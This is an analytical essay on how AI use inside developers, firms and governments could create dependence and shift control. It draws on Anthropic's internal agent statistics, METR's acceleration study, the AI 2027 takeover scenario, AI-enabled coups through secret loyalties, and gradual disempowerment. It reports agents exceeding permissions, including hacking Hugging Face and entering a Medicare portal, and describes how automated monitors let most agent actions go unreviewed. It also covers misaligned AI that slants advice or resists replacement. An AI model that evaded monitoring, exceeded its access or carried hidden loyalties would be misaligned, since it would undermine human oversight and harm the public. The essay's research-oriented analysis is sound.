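A developer doesn't have to buy its own models, and its staff can use a new one as soon as training ends. The Pentagon, by comparison, waited almost nine months for a version of ChatGPT it could use. In August 2026, Anthropic said it had no plan to release an internal "Model 2" that appeared more powerful than its best public model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had also trained a Model 3 and a Model 4 by October.

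Developers can also easily connect a model to their working systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a short prompt and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while a person would normally have needed two or three days. A benefits agency that wanted the same help would first need a security authorisation, a connector and probably an integrator.

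Vaintrob expects companies to stay ahead of governments, partly because of this early access and partly because a company that adapts too slowly may go out of business. She adds that a fixed delay matters more when AI improves faster. An agency that is always a year behind falls further behind in capability if each year brings twice as much progress.

### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

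Anthropic publishes more about its internal use of AI than other developers do, so most of the evidence comes from one company. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is a share of lines and excludes scripts and experiments. It gives little information about who decided what the code should do.

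The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. People now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, so another copy of Claude reads each proposed change first. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

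Claude's record on research is more mixed. In one experiment, Anthropic gave agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

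Anthropic also asked Claude what it would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred that suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be useful for helping researchers who are stuck, but not ready to replace them.

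In September Anthropic published a broader measure, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. The measure uses a scale from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" refers to AL4, where Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. That level falls somewhere between acting after approval and acting alone. No measured work had reached AL5. Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, so the 26% is a rough estimate by an interested party.

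Anthropic has accepted that software does most of the monitoring of AI agents in its own research. During one month, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform. Software checks every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, but only about 50 a week reach a person.

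These agents would also be hard to remove. One employee reported to colleagues having written no code for about five months. The company could switch the agents off at any time, but its engineers would be left with far more code than they have read, while competitors would still be using their own agents.

### Has AI doubled the speed of research?

Even if AI writes most of a company's code, the company's models don't necessarily improve much faster. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress in capabilities. In August, when Claude was writing most of its code, the company said its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The lack of a sustained doubling was good evidence against the more dramatic claims of acceleration.

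Newer evidence has weakened that argument. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that scores on a broad index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Its overall best guess was that progress had doubled in speed, but it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

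Staff who used the strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, which seems inconsistent with a doubling. Both figures could be right if AI speeds up only part of the work. If it makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged, a project that used to take 100 days now takes 45 + 55/12, or about 50. Speeding up that 55% even further would save at most another five days, because the other 45 days of work would remain. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them.

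Outsiders cannot easily check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check but said publishing the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Benchmarks also mostly measure well-specified tasks, so progress on them may not mean equal progress in research judgement.

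METR also thinks it's plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). On 9 November, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably didn't meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. I think the best estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is now roughly a factor of two, but this relies heavily on METR's judgement.

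### Few people can say no

There are few ways to stop an AI developer from using its own model. No procurement office reviews the decision, and affected members of the public cannot appeal it. The company sometimes stops itself. OpenAI, for example, paused some training after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. He also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety and that no outsider can tell whether it has kept to the rule.

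Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. These evaluators could answer part of this objection, although they might see a problem without being able to stop it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says that public evidence on automated AI research currently depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. A government might find out late that a developer's agents had become much more important to the developer's work.

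### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known account of how internal use could lead to influence over government is a piece of fiction with forecasts behind it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. They wrote it as a scenario of what might happen, and these are its main steps:

1. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, keeps its best models for its own research. They speed up the work, which produces better models sooner.
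2. China steals one of the models. The White House responds by putting military and intelligence staff on the company's security team.
3. The models become better than the company's researchers, who can no longer follow the details of what the models do.
4. Researchers find signs that the newest model is working against them, and somebody leaks this to the press. Officials join the company's leaders on a committee to oversee the project.
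5. In one ending, the committee carries on because China is only months behind. The model designs a successor that is loyal to it. That successor advises the company and the government, which give it more and more control over industry and the military, until it no longer needs people and kills them.

In the other ending, the committee slows down and builds models it can understand better. Humanity survives, but a handful of people end up with enormous power.

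In this story, the government approaches the company for security reasons and then comes to rely on the AI that the company already uses. Because the government never really chooses a product, an ordinary purchasing rule would come too late to matter.

Some of the early steps look more plausible than they did when the scenario came out. Anthropic has trained several models that it hasn't released, and its research appears to have sped up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi puts METR's result several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. The comparison is loose because the scenario's speed-up covers only better research methods, while METR's figure covers progress from all causes. For example, if growth in computing had supplied half of earlier progress and continued at the same pace, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double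 the overall rate of progress (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2).

The later steps have much less support. Faster research doesn't show that a model will hide its aims, or that officials will trust its advice on war. Real officials have also been willing to fall out with a developer, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. The scenario usefully illustrates how AI could enter government through the developer's own research, but each further step makes the whole scenario less likely.

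### Ordinary firms

Most businesses are far from this point, though estimates depend on who is surveyed. The US Census Bureau and McKinsey both ran surveys on AI in 2025.

| | Census Bureau, late 2025 | McKinsey, June and July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | About 1.2 million US businesses with employees, in rotating groups | 1,993 people at organisations in 105 countries |
| Question | Did the business use AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks? | Does the organisation regularly use AI in at least one function? |
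| Result | About 18% said yes | 88% said yes |

The Census Bureau and McKinsey results can both be right. The Census Bureau counts a small plumbing firm and a bank as one business each, and most businesses are small. McKinsey's respondents more often work for large organisations, where somebody is almost certain to use AI. The wording of the questions also affects the results. Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and about 10% of businesses said yes. Neither survey separates advanced AI from older kinds.

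McKinsey's other answers are better evidence of how deeply organisations have adopted AI. Only 23% of its respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of agents anywhere in the business, and 39% reported any effect on operating profit. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* suggests wider use, with 57% of organisations using agents for multi-step work. But Anthropic sells agents, and it surveyed technical leaders, who probably know more about agents than their colleagues.

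Ordinary firms come closest to matching the AI developers' use of AI in software work. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code, and a study in *Science* estimated that AI wrote about 29% of American functions in the programming language Python on the website GitHub, as Fortune (2026) reported. These figures are dated, and the current shares may be much higher.

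Companies that connect Claude to their own software hand over whole tasks. In September 2025, 77% of this use was automation, often with full delegation, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic* (2025). The figure is a share of traffic, not of companies, and people mostly build such connections to automate something. It still shows that private firms readily delegate narrow tasks when they own the data.

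### A hospital group, a bank and a university researcher

The Permanente Medical Group, whose doctors staff Kaiser Permanente's hospitals and clinics in northern California, uses an AI scribe that listens to appointments and drafts the medical notes. Tierney and colleagues reported in *NEJM Catalyst* in 2025 that doctors had used it in more than 2.5 million appointments and saved about 15,800 hours of paperwork, or only about 22 seconds per appointment. Many doctors also liked being able to look at the patient instead of the screen. A doctor has to check each note and sign it to approve it. The scribe doesn't decide treatment, but if it leaves out a symptom and the doctor doesn't notice, the next doctor may never learn of it.

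Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to test a tool that reads the patient's record during a visit and warns the clinician about possible mistakes. The clinician can ignore its advice. In a study of almost 40,000 visits, doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it. The study didn't find a clear difference in how patients felt afterwards.

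The bank BNY has given AI "digital employees" their own logins and human managers, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025. One type looks for weaknesses in the bank's code and writes repairs, and another checks payment instructions. Each works within a single team. A manager has to approve a repair before the coding agent can act on it. The separate logins make these agents easier to audit than ones that work through an employee's account.

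Universities have adopted chatbots widely and agents much less. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists, of whom 81% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% used coding agents. Suppose a researcher gives an agent 40,000 survey responses and asks whether unemployment affects voting. The agent writes the analysis, runs it, corrects its errors and returns a table, all without her involvement, and she decides whether to publish. But unless she gave instructions, the agent also decided how to handle respondents who skipped the income question, and that choice could change the answer.

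### How private use reaches public functions

A government can come to depend on AI that it never bought, because private companies do so much of its work. Since January 2026, the American Medicare programme, which insures older people, has used private companies in six states to review requests for certain treatments. The companies use AI to help with the reviews and earn a share of what Medicare saves. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request, so the AI formally only recommends. But a company that earns more by refusing more requests has little reason to give its clinicians time to disagree with the AI.

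Consultancies bring AI into the advice that governments use. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a review of the system that automatically penalises Australian jobseekers. The review cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Its text didn't disclose that AI had helped to write it. A corrected version said that Deloitte had used a language model licensed by the department that commissioned the review. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

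Companies that run essential networks have a different kind of influence, because public services stop working without them. BNY settles most trades in US government debt. PJM, which runs the electricity grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, announced in 2025 that it would work with Google on AI to speed up applications from new power plants. AT&T runs the dedicated phone network for US emergency services and has given its staff a generative AI tool for writing code and other tasks.

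A fault in a program that an AI agent wrote could affect a public service even if no official has ever used AI. The operator decides how carefully to test that program, unless a regulator or a contract requires more testing. The examples above do not show that a language model can move Treasury payments or cut off a fire brigade's communications. PJM's project concerns paperwork, and AT&T may keep its AI tools away from the emergency network.

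### Powers that companies lack

There is a good argument that private use of AI won't carry over to government. A developer can let agents rewrite its code because it owns the code and engineers can usually undo a mistake. It can't tax anyone, refuse a visa or send someone to prison, as a government can. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, argue that only the state currently combines the democratic mandate, constitutional accountability and legal continuity that legitimate government needs. They also think some decisions need a person who answers for them, however capable AI becomes. On this view, a welfare office can learn very little from a hospital's success with an AI scribe about whether an agent should decide claims.

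This argument is strong where the law reserves a decision for an official, but weaker for the work that leads up to the decision, which contractors already do. Engin and colleagues accept that companies now perform functions that used to belong to the state, and that companies deploy AI readily while public bodies often lack the skills and equipment to do so. They warn that this gap moves governing functions away from accountable institutions. Even if a government required an official to sign every decision, a company's software could still do most of the reasoning.

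Companies can also gain influence without taking over any public function. Vaintrob suggests that firms that use AI well could turn their profits into political power or lobby with AI. She also recommends preparing private alternatives for key government functions in case the state becomes too weak to perform them. That might be wise in an emergency, but it would give companies some of the responsibilities that now set governments apart.

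Developers' internal use of AI could matter a great deal even if governments adopt no new AI systems. Anthropic's agents help build the models its customers use, so if its monitors miss a defect, such as a hidden loyalty, the next update could carry it to hospitals, banks and ministries at the same time. These customers cannot inspect how the agents did the work, and Anthropic's own staff now read only a small part of it.

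## How use turns into dependence and control

A government office can become as dependent on AI as Anthropic's engineers now are, even if its system is much weaker than theirs and never has formal authority. Staff stop practising the work, leaders learn about problems mainly through the system's summaries, and the office closes down whatever it used before. Once an institution depends on AI, citizens may gradually lose influence over the institution. Someone who controls the AI could also use it to seize power, or the AI could pursue aims that nobody gave it.

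### How an office comes to depend on a system

Suppose a health ministry gets weekly reports from 200 hospitals. Twelve analysts read them, phone a hospital when something looks odd, and write a two-page briefing for the minister. The ministry then buys an AI system that reads all the reports in minutes and drafts the briefing for the analysts to check.

The analysts soon get less practice because they read fewer reports in full, and new recruits may never learn how. There is some evidence from medicine that skills fade this way. Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, but in only 22% of the colonoscopies they did without AI afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the AI was image recognition software,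 not a general-purpose model.

Institutions can lose skills before AI is good enough to replace them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that organisations have less reason to train people for work they expect to automate. If a ministry thinks AI will do all its analysis in three years, it may stop hiring analysts now.

The minister sees perhaps ten items from 200 reports, and she can't ask about a problem the briefing leaves out. Later briefings also propose a response, such as sending nurses to three hospitals. She can reject it, but someone then has to work out an alternative. Eventually the ministry stops phoning hospitals and moves most of its analysts elsewhere. The ministry is now locked in, although the system has only gone from informing her to recommending actions.

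Offices that use the same model may share its faults. Suppose a man applies to three agencies for help, and each wrongly refuses 5% of people like him. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three wrongly refuse him is 1 in 8,000. If all three use one model that misreads his documents in the same way each time, the chance is 1 in 20. A second copy of the model would also be a poor choice for checking his appeal, because it could repeat the mistake.

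One advantage of a shared model is that a single correction can fix a fault everywhere, if somebody finds it. Buying from several suppliers makes shared faults less likely, but their models learn from much of the same text and may still make some of the same mistakes. Government-wide purchases and national platforms such as the UAE's FedAI are the routes most likely to spread one fault across many offices.

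### The Chancellor Trap

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that control passes to whoever filters a leader's information and drafts the decisions, even if the leader still signs everything. It draws on three episodes from imperial China.

In the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer, and the rest learned not to contradict him. Niu compares this to training language models on people's ratings of their answers, which can teach a model to agree with its user. If a minister asks why her housing policy is working, the model may give her reasons even though the policy isn't working.

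Tang emperors used palace eunuchs as messengers because the regular bureaucracy was too slow for military orders. Over time, the eunuchs began to choose which reports the emperor saw first, and therefore which problems he treated as urgent. Many AI systems that answer questions about an institution's documents have a similar role. They search the whole archive but pass only the closest matches to the model, and the reader doesn't see the rest.

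The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 so that he could rule directly. But no emperor could answer every document alone, so secretaries attached slips with proposed replies. The emperor could rewrite a reply in red ink, but approving it was much easier than working out a better one, so the secretaries' drafts usually became the decisions.

The comparison has limits, because document search software has no ambitions of its own, as Zhao Gao and the eunuchs did. Control may instead pass to whoever sets up the software, such as the supplier, an integrator or a small team inside the ministry. It may also pass to nobody, for example if a programmer chooses a ranking method because it runs quickly and the method then influences policy for years without anyone intending it.

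Niu also tested part of the theory on ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024, using a public database of AI incidents. When a country's score for online government services rose by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance that the database recorded any incident there the next year fell by about 10 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise (p < 0.10). A second method gave a clearer result but could use only six of the countries.

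Digital governments may be good at dealing with failures before the public hears about them, or they may have fewer failures. Niu accepts that either explanation fits the data. The test deserves little weight anyway, because the database includes incidents at private companies and most of the period came before governments used language models.

Niu also cites the two big scandals in automated welfare. The Dutch scandal fits the theory fairly well because the public learned of the model so late. Robodebt, the Australian scandal, fits less well because the government continued the scheme long after critics had identified the problem.

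To keep these systems open to challenge, Niu wants them to record which documents they found but left out, and why. For serious decisions, officials would have to look at the evidence or write down their reasons before approving a draft. Important drafts would come with a case against them, and an independent safety team could block a system's release. These steps all take time, so a busy ministry might be tempted to drop them. The record of omitted documents looks most useful, because software can produce it easily and an auditor could use it to check whether, for example, complaints from one region are repeatedly left out.

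### If governments no longer need people

Niu is concerned with leaders who lose control to the systems that inform them. Kulveit and colleagues apply the idea of gradual disempowerment to citizens, who could lose influence over the whole state. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Governments serve people partly because they depend on them to pay taxes, staff offices, fight wars and obey most laws without force.
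2. This dependence may protect people even more than elections do. Dictators don't face real elections, but they still need police and soldiers.
3. AI could eventually do much of this work. Its profits could replace taxes on wages, and it could run offices and operate weapons.
4. Governments would have reasons to let it. Rival states might do so first, AI could cost less than officials, and it wouldn't build its own power base or refuse orders on grounds of conscience.
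5. A government that needs people less has less reason to serve them, and people have less power to make it do so.

Decent historical evidence supports the first step. States expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Governments that live off oil can tax their people lightly and use oil money to keep the army and powerful families loyal. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can survive a government's new source of income. However, Norway still needs its workers and taxpayers, unlike the state in this argument.

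The third step is still a prediction. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers' share of US national income has stayed around 60% for over a century. If AI were already making people economically unnecessary, that share should be falling sharply.

Elections could let people keep political influence after they lose economic importance, as long as their votes still decide who governs. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians compete hard for their votes. But retired people live among workers who can strike. If nobody could stop the country by striking, a government that wanted to weaken elections would have less to fear. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue but matter less, as politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means.

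Legal rights don't depend on a person's usefulness, and a court can order a department to stop using a system. But judges need officials to carry out their orders. Human officials don't always obey, as ICE's violations of court orders show. AI agents might obey courts more reliably than humans do if developers trained them to, but whoever controlled the agents could also change that.

A legislature's control of the budget is a weaker check once the government depends on an AI system. The legislature usually gets a chance each year to stop paying for a system, but it can't credibly threaten to cut off the only software that pays pensions. If a few AI companies came to pay most of the country's taxes, the finance ministry would also have a strong reason to keep them happy.

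These checks weaken the argument as a forecast that states will abandon their people, but it is more convincing as an explanation of why the checks may become harder to defend. The checks also depend on each other, since a court can't enforce the result of an election if officials ignore it and the legislature can't stop their pay.

If AI takes people's jobs, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They consider limits on AI mostly a stopgap and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment.

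Automating administrative decisions contributes most directly to this danger, because it replaces officials who can use discretion. Military and police AI could reduce the state's need for public cooperation, and private companies' use of AI could shift the tax base away from wages. A chatbot that helps a clerk write letters contributes much less to it.

### States that become too weak

A government could try to avoid this by using very little AI, but that has its own dangers. Bullock and colleagues draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think free societies survive in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society can each restrain the other. AI as capable as human experts could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. The state might become a "despotic Leviathan" that can watch and control everyone, or an "absent Leviathan" that can't govern people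 and companies with better AI than its own.

For example, a company's AI agents might rearrange its accounts across thirty countries every week, while the tax office still relied on auditors with spreadsheets. The company would soon pay roughly as much tax as it chose. Citizens could still vote, but the government they elected couldn't do much for them.

Private adoption adds most to this danger, especially if developers keep their best models for themselves. Bullock and colleagues therefore don't want governments to avoid AI. They favour technical safeguards, new ways for citizens to take part in decisions, and institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight. This aim is sensible, but a government worried about falling behind may buy AI before setting up the oversight.

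### Using AI to seize power

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone wanting it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the separate danger that a person or small group deliberately uses AI to take over a state. Coups have always needed helpers, who can refuse to take part. Some South Korean commanders refused orders during the country's 2024 constitutional crisis, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says they probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

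Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could remove the need for helpers:

- Singular loyalty: a leader replaces people with AI that openly obeys him. An army might buy robot soldiers in a hurry and train them to follow both the law and the president, without settling which comes first.
- Secret loyalty: an AI system appears to serve an institution but actually works for someone else. The head of an AI company could have its AI researchers build such a loyalty into the next model. That model could pass it on to its successors until an army bought one.
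- Exclusive access: a few people control AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

All of this would require AI that outperforms top human experts in the relevant fields, and the first two would also require institutions to deploy it widely. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but in April 2025 Davidson and colleagues considered such deception basic and easy to detect. Building a secret loyalty into a major model would also have taken a lot of work, and other employees would probably have noticed it. That protection weakens as AI does more of a developer's research and fewer people see how its models are made.

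Military adoption is the main route to singular loyalty, and developers' own use of AI is the main route to secret loyalty. Exclusive access could come from a company that keeps its best models private or from a single national project. In every case, surveillance would help a would-be dictator find opponents before they organised.

Davidson and colleagues think that good safeguards could make the risk of a coup very low. They want developers to audit models for secret loyalties and train them to refuse to help with a coup. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to prevent any one person from directing enough of it to take over. But coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so having several suppliers helps only if the forces outside the coup would resist.

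The Pentagon wants AI it can use for any lawful purpose. In theory, a model could be trained to accept this and still refuse to help with a coup. This is difficult in practice because the president, the courts and the legislature may disagree about what is lawful during a constitutional crisis. Someone has to decide in advance whose interpretation the model will follow, and the president has an obvious interest in that decision.

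### The civil service as a brake

A leader can also abuse power without a coup, by ordering officials to do things the law doesn't allow or the legislature didn't intend. Schneier and Sanders compare the civil service to ballast that slows abrupt changes. Laws never settle every detail, so thousands of officials use their own judgement. If AI agents did this work instead, most of that judgement would pass to whoever wrote their instructions. A president could then more easily get around Congress as well as the civil service.

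US agencies already use AI to check whether their work fits the president's orders. FedScoop reports that the Administration for Children and Families and two other health agencies listed AI uses for complying with executive orders or other administration policies. OMB's Eric Ueland has suggested using AI to read policy documents and keep agencies' work "consistent with presidential direction and presidential intent".

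If a department had 50,000 grants and each took an official half an hour to check, the job would take 25,000 hours, or a year's work for about 14 people. An AI model could produce a list of conflicts in a day or so. But officials doing the checks themselves would have many chances to delay, ask what the order meant, or decide that a doubtful grant was fine.

An elected president may expect agencies to follow lawful orders, and these tools only flag documents for staff, so their use isn't evidence of a plot. But a later president could give the same tools new instructions, for instance to find grants to organisations that had criticised him.

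Officials who act as a check on government can also delay policies that voters chose, and they don't always stop bad ones, such as Robodebt. An AI agent that reliably followed the law could in some cases be a better check than an official who is afraid of losing her job.

Forethought wants to build safeguards into government AI before it replaces many more people. It suggests training systems to follow the law rather than just their instructions, logging everything they do, and automatically reporting suspicious behaviour to an outside body. US lawmakers could attach such rules to the annual defence and intelligence bills, which they have to pass. AI leaves more records than a conversation between two officials, but the records help only if someone outside the leader's control can read them and act.

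Automated administration and national programmes weaken this brake the most. Automated administration removes officials who might object, and national programmes can give one central office control over many agencies' instructions.

### Misaligned systems with institutional access

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In an isolated test, it can't do much harm unless it gets out, but an institution that installs it has already given it accounts and data, and the staff trust its work. It might give slightly slanted advice, leave out a warning or make itself harder to replace, and any of these could look like an ordinary mistake. If many offices ran copies of it, they might all have the same problem at once.

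More evidence supports the weaker claim that agents sometimes exceed their permissions. The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal was trying to finish a research task. Nothing in that incident suggests that the agent was seeking power or following a long-term plan, but the incident does show that developers can't assume an agent will stay within its permissions.

A coup could also let a misaligned system take over. Davidson and colleagues think someone might seize power with AI that only seemed loyal, then lose that power to the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong adds that such a person would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it. Someone trying to escape human checks would therefore also remove many of the checks on the AI.

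Developers' internal use contributes most to this danger, because an unnoticed flaw there could reach every customer in the next update. Agents on military networks are the second-largest contributor, because they may have wide access and act faster than anyone can review their actions. Narrow permissions, independent monitoring and a working alternative limit the damage, but they are much easier to introduce before an institution depends on the system.

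### AI as a tool that institutions can limit

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) are more optimistic about control. They expect AI to change society a great deal, as electricity and the internet did, but to remain a tool that people can and should control. They argue that institutions can restrict AI's permissions, monitor it, audit it and install fail-safes without solving the whole problem of giving it the right aims. They expect more and more human work to consist of such supervision. They also think that poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using.

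Narayanan and Kapoor cite about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, even though newer ones existed. They conclude that safety concerns already limit the use of AI where mistakes are serious. They want societies to become more resilient, so that they can absorb failures and recover. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence could backfire, for instance by leaving AI in the hands of a few organisations.

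Like Kulveit and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor worry about mass surveillance, concentrated power and the erosion of democracy, and they think these problems matter more if AI is a normal technology. They mainly dispute the idea that AI itself will escape control.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that *AI as Normal Technology* focuses on the most cautious institutions, when the boldest users matter more. Hospitals may be slow to buy prediction software, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without involving their hospitals. The group, which published *AI 2027*, also doubts that control is enough if the AI's own aims are wrong. The figure for doctors shows that people can start using AI without their institution's help, but it is weaker support for the doubt about control, because a doctor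 who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion can still ignore it.

Other critics question what "normal" means. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that AI's effects could arrive gradually and still be unlike those of any earlier technology. A forum post, *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer*, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe company heads leaving most big decisions to AI. If the post describes the interview fairly, those executives would have about as much control as a Ming emperor approving replies that his secretaries had drafted on slips. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, are closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view, and criticise writers who treat artificial general intelligence as a magic substance that will dissolve human institutions.

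The claim that mistakes will discourage careless use is weaker for governments than for companies. A shop whose AI keeps sending the wrong orders loses customers. A benefits agency whose AI wrongly refuses claims may save money, at least until a court intervenes, and its claimants can't go to a competitor. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that institutions can control AI if they keep investing in the staff and rules they need, but it is much less certain that they will keep doing so once the AI works well most of the time.

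An institution can at least test how much control it still has. The health ministry could switch off its system for one week a year and have the analysts write the briefing from the raw reports. This would take about 2% of their time. If they struggled, or found a problem the system had left out of its briefings for months, the ministry would find out while it still had analysts to retrain.

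## What sets the pace, and which actors can move first

An office that adopts AI over ten years has time to notice its analysts losing their skills, while one that adopts it in six months may not. The pace depends on hiring, budgets and old databases as well as how good the models are. It also varies between institutions, because an army, a welfare ministry and an AI company have different data, legal powers and opponents.

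### Staff, budgets and old systems

Much of the evidence on what slows governments down comes from the United States. Brookings found more than 56,000 federal listings for technical jobs since 2016. Only about 1,600 of them (just under 3%) mentioned AI. The yearly number of listings mentioning AI rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, after the Biden administration ordered a hiring drive. The Trump administration then cut the workforce. From the start of 2025 until Brookings published its findings in April 2026, agencies advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Many people hired in the drive were probably still on probation when the cuts began, which made them easier to dismiss. It's unclear how many left.

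Job listings are an imperfect measure, since one listing can fill several posts and a good data engineer may not have "AI" in the job description. But Vaintrob also reports that private-sector listings are four times as likely as public-sector ones to be AI-related. An agency without AI expertise can still buy a chatbot, but it will have more trouble connecting an agent to its records or judging whether a contractor has tested the agent properly.

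Federal agencies find it hard to move money quickly. They start planning a budget about a year and a half before the financial year begins. For the year from October 2027 to September 2028, they had to start in about April 2026, so they had to guess what AI would do and cost up to nearly two and a half years ahead. The Technology Modernization Fund offers more flexible money and has supported more than 60 projects at 34 agencies, including $18.2 million for generative AI at the State Department. However, agencies generally have to repay it from later savings or budgets, which discourages some from applying. Approvals can also be slow, and a survey asking the public about a new tool can need six to nine months of them.

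Old systems slow down agents more than chatbots, because an agent that renews permits may need records from several offices. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, an average of 63% of public institutions are connected to their national system for exchanging data. If a service needs records from three institutions, and each independently has a 63% chance of being connected, the chance that all three are connected is about 25% (0.63³). The real figure may be higher, since institutions that work together often connect together, but one unconnected institution can still force a clerk to copy data by hand.

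Officials also have good personal reasons to be cautious. If an official approves a tool that fails, she may have to explain it to a committee, whereas few people will notice if she turns down a useful one. Brookings interviewed current and former technologists at eight agencies, and several who had expanded a pilot said it mattered that a supervisor had explicitly let them experiment. White House orders also helped protect some of them from blame. Staff can also ignore a tool. Public First found that in workplaces where AI was built into the systems but enthusiasm was low, 39% of public servants had never used it.

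### Public distrust

About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% four years earlier, according to Pew figures that Brookings cites. In a 2024 OECD survey, 77% of people said adapting to automation and new technologies should be a high national priority, but only 41% trusted their government to regulate them appropriately.

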